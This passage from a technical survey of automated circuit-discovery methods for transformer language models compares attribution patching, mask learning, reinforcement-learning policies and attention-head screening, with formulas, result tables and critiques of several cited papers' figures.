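(β_q + γ_q) · (β_k + γ_k) = β_q · β_k + β_q · γ_k + γ_q · β_k + γ_q · γ_k.

Only β_q · β_k counts as relevant. The relevant and irrelevant parts add up exactly wherever the mixed terms are assigned, but the assignment matters for K-composition. When a previous-token head marks a key and the query comes from the current token, their match is γ_q · β_k, which this rule treats as irrelevant. The previous-token head can still contribute to the relevant part through the values.

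The search by Hsu and colleagues works backwards from the output:

1. Make the output the target.
2. Carry the split forward from every earlier head to the target, and keep the heads with the greatest relevance.
3. Remove any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
4. Make the newly found heads the next targets, and repeat until the circuit performs like the full model or stops improving.

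In the first round, relevance is the task metric computed from β. In later rounds, it is the total size of β at the targets relative to γ. This measure ignores sign, which helps the search find negative name movers. The search selects heads rather than edges, and it doesn't separate direct from indirect effects.

The method from Hsu and colleagues took seconds, while ACDC took hours. It recovered the heads of three hand-found circuits with an average score of 97 per cent, where chance would give 50. It can also treat a head at each position as a separate node. For the indirect-object task, the best circuit contained 0.4 per cent of these nodes. For the documentation task, where the researchers did not split heads by position, it contained 31.3 per cent of the heads. The hand-found circuits still performed better than automated ones of the same size. The researchers searched only attention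 heads, and they had to tune how many to keep in each round.

### Relevance in place of the gradient

*RelP* (Jafari, 2025) describes relevance patching, which keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces each gradient in the backward pass with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among its components layer by layer. Many of its rules conserve relevance, meaning that the shares going into a layer add up to the amount coming out.

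For min(a, 1) at a = 2, a conserving rule assigns the whole output of 1 to a, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the corrupted value is 0, patching reduces a by 2, and the rule correctly estimates that the output falls by 1. The gradient, which is 0 at a = 2, can be more accurate for other corrupted values. If the corrupted value is 1, patching doesn't change the output, but the rule estimates a drop of 0.5.

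On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates for MLP outputs had almost no correlation with exact patching (0.006), while relevance patching's correlation was 0.956. Jafari also used relevance patching to find circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, without the extra passes that integrated gradients requires. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes adding a second-order correction to attribution patching's linear estimate.

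### Animacy in four models

EAP-IG is still widely used. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) applies it to find which parts of a model to change when editing its knowledge, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in a large-scale comparison because it can score all components at once.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used it to study how models tell people from things. Their clean prompts call for a person, as in "The victim was examined by the", and their corrupted prompts call for a cause, as in "The victim was blinded by the". The metric is the average logit of some 400 to 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number for things. It had the right sign on both prompts in 45 to 50 per cent of 9,532 pairs, against 25 per cent by chance. The researchers used only these pairs for the search, 500 per model, so the circuits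 describe only how the models succeed.

Each circuit was enlarged until it reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The circuits then contained 1.74 per cent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 per cent in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Searches with different samples of prompts gave circuits that shared 80 to 100 per cent of their combined edges.

Punzo and colleagues then removed the 20 highest-scoring edges from each full model. For comparison, they removed other sets of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, using nine bands of neighbouring ranks and 100 random samples. They also tested the circuits on new prompts that call for names instead of common nouns:

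| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 edges | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 | Accuracy of the circuit on new prompts and answers | Accuracy of the full model on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 17% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 52% | 94% |

The ranking clearly put essential edges first. A new search after removing the circuit found no backup, with faithfulness below 0.001 in every model. However, the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer was among the most important, and removing it would probably disable a backup circuit too, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. The last two columns show how closely the circuits depend on the prompts and answers used to find them. The circuits did better when only the prompts or only the answers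 changed than when both did, although Qwen's circuit got just 33 per cent right with new prompts.

### Gradients pooled over paraphrases

All the edge-scoring methods above need a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in the right detail. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) introduced *spectral circuit analysis*, which doesn't need one. The method still needs a contrast at the output, because its loss compares a right answer with a wrong one, but at the input it uses paraphrases instead of contrasting prompts.

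For each task they take 100 examples and write each in five ways. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, instead of its activations, and average it over the five versions. Wording that varies between paraphrases should partly cancel, leaving what the task itself requires. For the heads of each layer, and separately for its MLP weights, they stack the 100 averages into a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of it, and they keep enough of these to cover 95 per cent of the squared total. A head's score is the product of two numbers:

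- how consistently the gradients in its layer point the same way across examples;
- how large a share of the main directions falls on the head's own weights, adjusted for its number of weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting rankings on twelve tasks by patching the top heads and measuring how quickly the behaviour changed. In GPT-2 Small, their method changed the behaviour about as quickly as EAP and EAP-IG on nine tasks. On the other three, it needed about 20 to 40 heads to reach a level that the EAP-IG variants reached with 5 to 15. Rankings based on the plain size or direction of the same gradients did worse on all twelve tasks, so the decomposition contributes something. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the method was about as quick as EAP and EAP-IG on only six tasks, and the test was unstable on the two Greater-Than tasks.

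On the indirect-object task, the top ten heads ranked by spectral analysis all belonged to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. It ranked name movers especially high, at position 2.3 on average compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. Over the full ranking it did worse, with an average precision of 0.694 against 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. Most of the gap lies between ranks 15 and 50, where EAP finds the induction and duplicate-token heads and spectral analysis does not. One possible reason is that the spectral score uses only a head's value and output weights, not the query and key weights with which an induction head finds its match.

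## Learning which parts to keep

Gradient scores rank each edge separately, and the researcher then decides how many to keep. Mask learning instead gives each node or edge a number between 0 and 1 (together, the *mask*) and uses gradient descent to adjust all the numbers at once, so that the model keeps its behaviour with as few parts as possible. The metric and the pairs of prompts still set the two endpoints of the search.

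### Switches between 0 and 1

In the formula for testing a candidate circuit, each edge e had a switch that was either 1 or 0. Mask learning replaces it with a mask mₑ that can take any value in between. An edge with mₑ = 0.7 carries 70 per cent of its clean value and 30 per cent of its corrupted one. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training changes only the masks, to minimise

average KL divergence from the full model + λ · (number of edges with mₑ > 0).

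The first term preserves the behaviour. The second is the *sparsity term*, and λ sets the price of keeping an edge.

Gradient descent can't minimise the sparsity term directly because the term counts the edges with nonzero masks. Lowering a mask from 0.6 to 0.5 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero until the mask reaches 0 and the count drops. Using the sum of the mask values instead would provide a gradient, but training might then leave an edge's mask at 0.3. A subgraph either includes an edge or leaves it out, so the mask would have to be rounded at the end, which can change the model's output.

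The usual workaround, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma devised for compressing networks, makes each mask random. Training adjusts a number θ for each edge, and every step draws a fresh mask from it:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β), where σ is the sigmoid function and β a fixed temperature.
3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cut off whatever lies outside 0 and 1: m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

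The cut-off makes exact zeros and ones common. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the mask is exactly 0 in 17 per cent of draws and exactly 1 in another 17 per cent. Lowering θ to −4 makes it 0 in 92 per cent of draws. The probability that a mask is above 0 changes smoothly with θ, so the sum of these probabilities can replace the count of nonzero masks.

Another workaround is the *straight-through estimator*. The forward pass rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the backward pass computes gradients as though no rounding had happened.

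### From weights to edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used random masks to test whether a pretrained language model contains a subnetwork that can do a given task. Their method, subnetwork probing, masks single weights, neurons or layers and sets whatever it removes to zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same loss, then applies a threshold at the end to turn the masks into zeros and ones.

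Masks on weights reveal little about how information travels through the model. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) applied them to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The masks removed 98 per cent of the weights, but 94 per cent of the nodes still had at least some weights left, and every edge remained.

Bhaskar and colleagues therefore put the masks on edges in their 2024 method, Edge Pruning. Components normally read one shared residual stream, but with edge masks each component needs its own mixture of clean and corrupted values. Edge Pruning changes the architecture to keep every earlier output in a list and add up a separate mixture for each component, which takes more memory.

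Instead of a fixed price λ, Edge Pruning uses a target. If s is the share of edges removed so far and t the target, the sparsity term is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Training gradually raises the target t from 0 and increases λ₁ and λ₂ as long as the circuit is too large. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, even though no circuit can reach it, because runs tend to end slightly below the target. Training with edge masks alone had difficulty reaching small circuits, so they also gave each node its own mask, which can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

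They compared three methods on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4 per cent of GPT-2 Small's edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

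Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were worse than guessing. Edge Pruning matched ACDC's best comparable circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. Its running time hardly grew with the number of examples because the researchers held the number of training steps fixed. Edge Pruning's advantage was small on a single-template version of the task and on predicting "he" or "she", where simpler approximations may be good enough. The comparison left out EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time.

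Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit with prompts that give instructions and another with prompts that give three worked examples:

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with worked examples |
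|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Worked-example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The search needed 32 H100 processors. Even a circuit with 0.03 per cent of the edges was too large to interpret fully, and the researchers examined only a small region of it by hand.

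### Pruning weights and edges together

DiscoGP, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns masks for weights and edges together, using the straight-through estimator. Its loss has three parts:

loss = faithfulness loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λ_s · sparsity loss.

The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives the same answers as the full model. For the completeness loss, DiscoGP inverts every mask, which leaves only the parts outside the circuit. This loss is lowest when those parts give every possible answer the same probability. A circuit should therefore have a high completeness loss if the parts outside it can still do the task.

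On the indirect-object task, DiscoGP kept 1.8 per cent of the weights and 2.0 per cent of the edges. This circuit chose the right name every time, while the rest of the model was right 49.2 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing. Removing ACDC's circuit also reduced the rest of the model to about 50 per cent, so this completeness test did little to distinguish the methods on this task. The difference was clearer on grammatical agreement, where the rest of the model scored 26 per cent without DiscoGP's circuit and 55 per cent without ACDC's.

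The circuit ACDC found for the indirect-object task was right only 51.6 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that patching finds circuits that cannot do the task. However, they replaced removed parts with zeros, while ACDC had searched with corrupted activations. They defend using zeros by arguing that corrupted activations still contain most of the original information. On this task, the clean and corrupted values on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

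That similarity also makes patching specific, since patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. A circuit that has to work when the rest of the model is set to zero must also include the parts that any sentence needs. This would explain why DiscoGP kept every MLP layer and more of the heads in early layers. ACDC's low accuracy under zero ablation therefore does not show that it failed to find the parts that process the difference between the prompts.

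### One ordering for every circuit size

Each run of these methods gives a circuit of one size, so a researcher who wants another size has to train again. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that learns a single ordering of all the components. The first k components in the ordering form the circuit of size k, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls.

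The method gives each of N components a score, which starts at 0, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to N − 1.
2. Draw a clean and a corrupted prompt.
3. Set each component's mask to σ(score + c), choosing the constant c so that all the masks add up to k.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, with each component's output mixed with its corrupted value according to its mask.
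5. Compute the task metric and adjust the scores along its gradient.

Step 3 is a soft version of choosing the top k. Suppose three components have scores of 4, 0 and −4. With k = 1, the constant is about −2.01 and the masks are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00. With k = 2, it is 2.01 and the masks are 1.00, 0.88 and 0.12. A larger budget raises every mask, and the component with the highest score always has the highest mask. When k is small, the metric can be good only if the most important components have the highest scores, so using random budgets trains the ordering at every size. The budget fixes the sum of the masks, so no sparsity term is needed. The masks are also smooth functions of the scores, so training needs no rounding, and only the finished circuit uses hard zeros and ones.

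Arora and colleagues prove that this procedure starts out as a gradient method. Before the first update, all the scores are equal and every mask is t = k/N, so the model runs at a point between the corrupted and the clean state. Random budgets pick random points along this path. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the expected score of component H is approximately

(η/6) · (IG_H − average IG over all components),

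IG_H = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · g_H(t) dt.

Here g_H(t) is the difference between the component's current and corrupted values, multiplied by the metric's gradient, with every mask set to t. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This is a form of integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, with more weight on the middle of the path. The extra weight comes from the sigmoid, whose slope is t(1 − t) where its value is t.

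For the metric min(a, 1) from the previous section, with a running from 0 to 2, IG_H and the true effect are both 1. If the metric levelled off at 0.5 instead, IG_H would be 0.31 and the true effect 0.5. Only the first step has this link to integrated gradients. Once the scores differ, the method measures each component's gradient while the high-ranked components are mostly clean and the low-ranked ones mostly corrupted. Training can therefore correct the initial ranking for interactions that a single gradient score misses. The exact result also depends on the optimiser. With Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, the first step can depend mainly on the sign of each gradient rather than its size.

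The method used 500 training examples to rank nodes and 5,000 to rank edges, with one backward pass per example. In September 2026 it led the public leaderboard of the MIB benchmark for edge circuits. Arora and colleagues also trained two older mask methods repeatedly to cover the same range of sizes, which took about 50 times as much compute and produced worse circuits. Those circuits were not required to nest, but on average 90 to 97 per cent of each smaller circuit's components also appeared in the larger ones. This supports the assumption that one ordering can work for all sizes, at least on these tasks.

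The advantage is less clear for small circuits. On a measure that gives them more weight, the method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and did slightly worse for others. The method's faithfulness scores are also higher when a circuit's logit difference exceeds the full model's, and a later comparison found that much of its lead came from this.

### Components that take over

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method called JuntaLearner. It targets components that take over when others fail, such as the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit. The researchers measured an effect of only 0.14 for the main name movers, because the backups compensate for them, and 0.74 for the backups. A ranking by individual effects would therefore put the backups first.

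Philosophers of causation have a similar puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. The fact held fixed is called a *witness*.

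In a transformer, the witnesses are components downstream of the ones under test. For a set M of components and a set W of witnesses, the effect is

effect(M; W) = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with M corrupted and W held at its clean values),

where Y is the task metric and all other components recompute as usual. A backup that serves as a witness keeps the low output it had in the clean run and cannot compensate. With witnesses, the effect of the main name movers rises to 1.16, and that of the backups is 0.60.

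Nobody knows in advance which components are backups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many choices of M and W. They call this average the *witness-integrated set effect*. Testing every set is impossible, and JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give each attention head a trainable number, starting at 0.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and take the k heads with the highest totals as M.
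3. Choose a fixed fraction of the heads downstream of M at random as W. The fraction can be zero.
4. Measure effect(M; W) on several pairs of prompts, and use a straight-through gradient to make damaging sets more likely.
5. Reduce k in stages. For GPT-2 Small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

Large sets often contain both a component and its backup, so corrupting the whole set reveals their joint effect. Smaller sets then help separate the individual heads. The final ranking adds up the gradients from the whole run, after normalising each step and limiting any single step's influence. The researchers describe these adjustments as engineering choices that do not follow from the theory.

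JuntaLearner looks for heads whose corruption destroys the behaviour, while Matryoshka Attribution looks for components that preserve it when everything else is corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore used three measures, on five tasks in each of three models. *Removal* is the damage from corrupting the circuit, as a share of the damage from corrupting all heads. *Specificity* is removal minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The third measure is faithfulness. They averaged each over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits:

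| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scores in the first row are optimistic because the researchers chose each setting by the same score that the table reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beat exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. Its clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower.

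The results also give little support for using witnesses in the search. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. The standard settings for all three models use no witnesses. But starting with large sets and shrinking them improved every measure on every model compared with testing single heads throughout. Most of the improvement seems to come from corrupting a component and its possible backups together.

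### A policy trained to remove edges

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka trained one neural network, a *policy*, to find circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 Small. The policy receives a description of each edge, including its EAP-IG score and the layers and types of component it connects. At each step it can stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or remove all the remaining edges out of one component, but it cannot restore an edge.

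The training method is reinforcement learning. After each removal, the policy receives a reward equal to the change in

w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K the number at the start and f the circuit's faithfulness. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target τ.

Khadka trained the policy on four variants each of the indirect-object task, Greater-Than and the documentation task, then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours. He also gave it a short period of extra training on each new behaviour. The table compares the number of edges in its circuits with fresh searches, which had to reach a faithfulness of 0.9:

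| New behaviour | Frozen policy | Policy after extra training | Fresh ACDC search | Fresh EAP-IG search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 | 67 | 100 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 163 | 700 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 103 | 100 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 108 | Not reached |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 155 | 2,000 |
| Country and capital | 753 | 650 | Not reached | Not reached |
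| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 217 | 2,000 |

Some of the frozen policy's circuits were below 0.9, and the lowest was 0.83, for the simple syllogism. After extra training, all seven were between 0.89 and 0.995. Where ACDC reached the target, its circuits were still about three to six times smaller.

Running the policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, fewer than the 3,400 to 9,800 that ACDC needed on these seven. But the extra training adds about 40,000 passes for each behaviour, and the original training took about 600,000. The policy needs fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC only without the extra training, when its circuits are largest.

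Some of what the policy learned carries over to new behaviours. Policies trained from scratch on a single new behaviour, for more than twice as long as the extra training, ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the policy's. The policy also does more than copy the EAP-IG ranking. A circuit of the same size chosen by score alone would have left out between 30 and 50 per cent of the edges the policy kept, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka checked.

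The policy cannot handle 32,000 edges, so it still depends on that ranking. It starts with the 3,000 highest-scoring edges and cannot recover any others. Khadka left out induction for this reason, since in GPT-2 Small he needed about 16,000 candidate edges before they contained a faithful circuit for it.

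## Screening for known head types before the search

Khadka's gradient-based shortlist of edges was unsuitable for induction, but attention patterns can also be used to narrow the candidates. A few forward passes show where every head in a model attends, whereas path patching requires new passes for each head tested. A researcher can therefore screen all the heads first and use path patching only on those that match a pattern the task seems to require.

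A search tests connections between pairs of heads, so screening cuts the number of tests by a larger share than the number of heads. If a screen keeps 30 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small, spread evenly over the layers, about 9 per cent of the 9,504 pairs remain, or roughly 855.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, May 2026) describes a three-step recipe. It ranks heads by how varied their outputs are, screens them for six attention patterns, and removes the selected heads to test whether this does more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. The recipe identifies a group of heads but not the edges between them. Xu recommends it as a quick filter before slower methods, but did not run a method such as ACDC on the shortlist, so nobody has measured how much time it saves.

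### Ranking heads by how varied their outputs are

An induction head copies different tokens on different prompts, so its output varies. A head that always attends to the first token puts out nearly the same vector every time. To measure the difference, one collects a head's output at the same position on many prompts and stacks the outputs as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σᵢ for its strength. The *participation ratio* is

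PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

It is roughly the number of directions the head uses. Suppose a head's output has only two numbers and there are four prompts:

| Outputs on the four prompts | σ² | Shares p | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) every time | 4 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) three times, (0, 1) once | 3 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| (1, 0) twice, (0, 1) twice | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

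The more common definition of the participation ratio, 1 / Σ pᵢ², gives 1.6 in the second case and the same values in the other two.

Xu tried this on a 51-million-parameter model that learned to repeat a code word from earlier in a story. The ratio for four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 between training steps 400 and 1,000, as the model learned the task. These heads attend to the place where the code word first appeared.

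A high ratio at a single moment can mislead, because an untrained head spreads its attention widely and so has a varied output too. In the Pythia models, first-layer heads start at about 60 and fall to between 2 and 30. The ranking therefore adds up the ratio over training checkpoints t:

score = Σₜ max(PRₜ − 1, 0) · Δ log(tokensₜ).

In a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, 28 of the 30 highest-ranked heads had a recognisable pattern. Fourteen attended to their own position, nine were previous-token heads and five were induction heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes from such counts that 17 to 19 per cent of heads are specialised, regardless of model size. However, the paper counted only the top 30 of 144 heads and the top 80 of 384, so the figure could not have exceeded 21 per cent. A different counting method gave shares of 5 to 27 per cent in three larger models.

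The ranking also becomes less useful as models grow. In Pythia 410M, only three of the eleven induction heads were among the top 30. In models with about a billion active parameters, the top of the list consists mostly of general-purpose heads in the first two layers. For these models, the recipe is to screen every head regardless of its rank.

### Screening for six patterns

The screen measures how much each head attends to six kinds of target. Three of them are the targets of induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and the other three are:

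- **First-token:** the start of the text, where many heads put attention they have no other use for.
- **Self:** the current token.
- **Local:** the tokens two to five places back.

*Selectivity* compares the attention on the target with the average attention on other positions. If a head puts a share a of its attention on one target among T tokens, then

selectivity = a / ((1 − a) / (T − 1)).

The test sequences have 256 tokens. A head that attends equally to every token has a selectivity of 1×. A head that puts 20 per cent of its attention on the target has a selectivity of 0.2 / (0.8 / 255), or about 64×, and one that puts 99 per cent there has a selectivity of about 25,000×.

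The formula printed in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* divides by 1 / (T − k), where k is the number of targets, so no head could score above 255× on these sequences. The paper reports a previous-token head at 27,776×, so the calculation presumably used the attention that the other positions actually received instead.

Xu recommends a threshold of 2× for a first filter, which leaves 21 to 38 per cent of heads. This test is very loose, because a head can pass with less than 1 per cent of its attention on the target. For the final groups, the thresholds are 50× for induction heads (about 16 per cent of attention) and 100× for previous-token heads (about 28 per cent).

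The paper supports the 2× filter by noting that it keeps every head above 10×, but any threshold below 10× would do that. Removing all heads above successively lower thresholds gives better support. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above 50× cut induction accuracy from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent, and removing the eleven above 10× cut it to zero. In OLMo 1B, two heads above 100× accounted for nearly the whole effect. A 2× filter would keep all of these heads.

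### Comparing the damage with random heads

In the 124-million-parameter model, the researcher removed six heads picked by the ranking and tested the model on random sequences that contain one repeated token:

| Heads removed | Induction accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| The six picks | 0.85% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 10.6% |
| All heads in those layers | 0% |

Removing the six selected heads did about 2.8 times as much damage as removing the random heads. (The paper's stated ratio of four does not match its own figures.) Three of the six are induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three are previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. They may still matter as a group, since several previous-token heads can supply an induction head with the same information about the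 previous token.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested three models with about a billion active parameters, removing three or four induction heads from each, then eight or nine previous-token heads:

| Model | No heads removed | Induction heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
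| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The models could barely do the task to begin with, which left little room to measure a loss. OLMo went from 20 correct answers on 2,000 test sequences to one. Its initial score of 1 per cent still shows some ability, since guessing would get about one in 10,000 right. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused a drop of 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 for removing the previous-token heads.

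The random controls are also unreliable. The paper gives the same control figures for both groups of heads, although one group is at least twice as large as the other, so at least one comparison probably used the wrong number of random heads. When Xu drew nine random sets to match Pythia's eleven heads above 10×, accuracy after removal ranged from 0.65 to 36 per cent. Some of these removals made the model much better at induction, and Xu could not explain why. For OLMoE, eight new random draws for comparison with its own wider group gave accuracies between 3.85 and 15.6 per cent. The 1.30 per cent in the table may therefore have been an unlucky draw, in which case the real contrast is larger than the table shows.

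A test on web text supports the OLMoE result. At positions where the next token had already appeared in the text, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

The small code-word model shows how far a list of heads can be reused. Xu trained it six times with different random seeds, and the ranking picked a different set of heads each time. For two of the seeds, Xu also removed each model's picks from the other model:

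| Heads removed | Accuracy, seed 42 | Accuracy, seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Picks from seed 42 (first layer) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Picks from seed 271 (last two layers) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |

Disturbing the heads picked for seed 271 does little or no damage to the seed 42 model. The heads picked for seed 42 damage both models when disturbed, and in seed 271 they do slightly more damage than that model's own picks. The ranking for seed 271 therefore seems to have missed four heads that matter as much as the ones it found. But no test disturbed random first-layer heads in that model, so part of the damage could come from disturbing any heads in the first layer.

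A list of heads is safer to reuse on the same model after further training. In the 124-million-parameter model, the same five heads still passed the induction threshold 8,000 steps after its training data switched from one collection of web text to another.

### Shortlists that need no known pattern

A screen for known patterns will miss heads whose patterns nobody thought to include. Two methods from 2025 shorten the list of candidate heads without requiring predefined patterns.

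Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, short for Accelerated Path Patching, borrow a technique from pruning, which makes models cheaper to run by removing parts. The pruning method FLAP scores heads from the size of their weights and activations, using ordinary prompts. It can discard heads that become active only in a particular task. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a second version that uses the difference between clean and corrupted activations X:

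score = |W| · ‖X_clean − X_corrupted‖.

This favours heads that respond to the detail under study, but it can miss previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token on both prompts. The researchers merge the lists from the two versions to keep both kinds of head. They then run an automatic form of path patching on the merged list, which keeps the heads whose effect differs from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations.

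Andersen and colleagues report that the merged list removes 56 per cent of heads on average. Their results for four models and five tasks range from 56 to 74 per cent, so 56 looks more like the minimum. The whole procedure took 59.63 to 93.27 per cent less computation than path patching on all heads. The cost was some loss of heads and performance, where performance is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit preserves:

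| Model and task | Heads found without shortlist | Performance | Heads found with shortlist | Performance | Share of original heads found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 21 | 97% | 19 | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-2 Small, induction | 22 | 93% | 16 | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-2 Large, indirect object | 193 | 93% | 92 | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induction | 10 | 68% | 6 | 65% | 40% |

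Over all 20 combinations, average performance fell from 76 to 70 per cent, and the faster search found about 64 per cent of the original heads. Much of the loss happens before path patching begins. In GPT-2 Large, the merged list for the indirect-object task contained only 53 per cent of the heads that the full search had found, so no later step could recover the rest. Some of the missing heads may be unnecessary, since the full search had kept more than a quarter of the model's heads, which is a lot for one task.

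Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, shorten a list of edges instead. They score all edges with EAP, discard those with very low scores, and use the remaining scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, with about 94 per cent of edges removed, they obtained:

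| Method | Time | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 3.13 | – |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 seconds | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid took 46 per cent less time than Edge Pruning to find a circuit of about the same quality. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP lost when used alone to reach this size. These heads have low individual scores because they work through the name movers, so a filter has to be loose enough to keep them.

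Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model and did not tune the filter. Induction would be a harder case, as Khadka's gradient-based shortlist showed. An attention screen should do better there because it can detect induction heads directly.

### Heads that models reuse across tasks

Screening for induction heads is easy to justify when the task is induction. For other tasks, a shortlist of known head types makes sense only if the model reuses those heads.

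*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses path patching to compare GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the indirect-object task and a question about colours. In the colour task, the prompt lists objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 important heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78 per cent) appear in both. In both circuits, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer.

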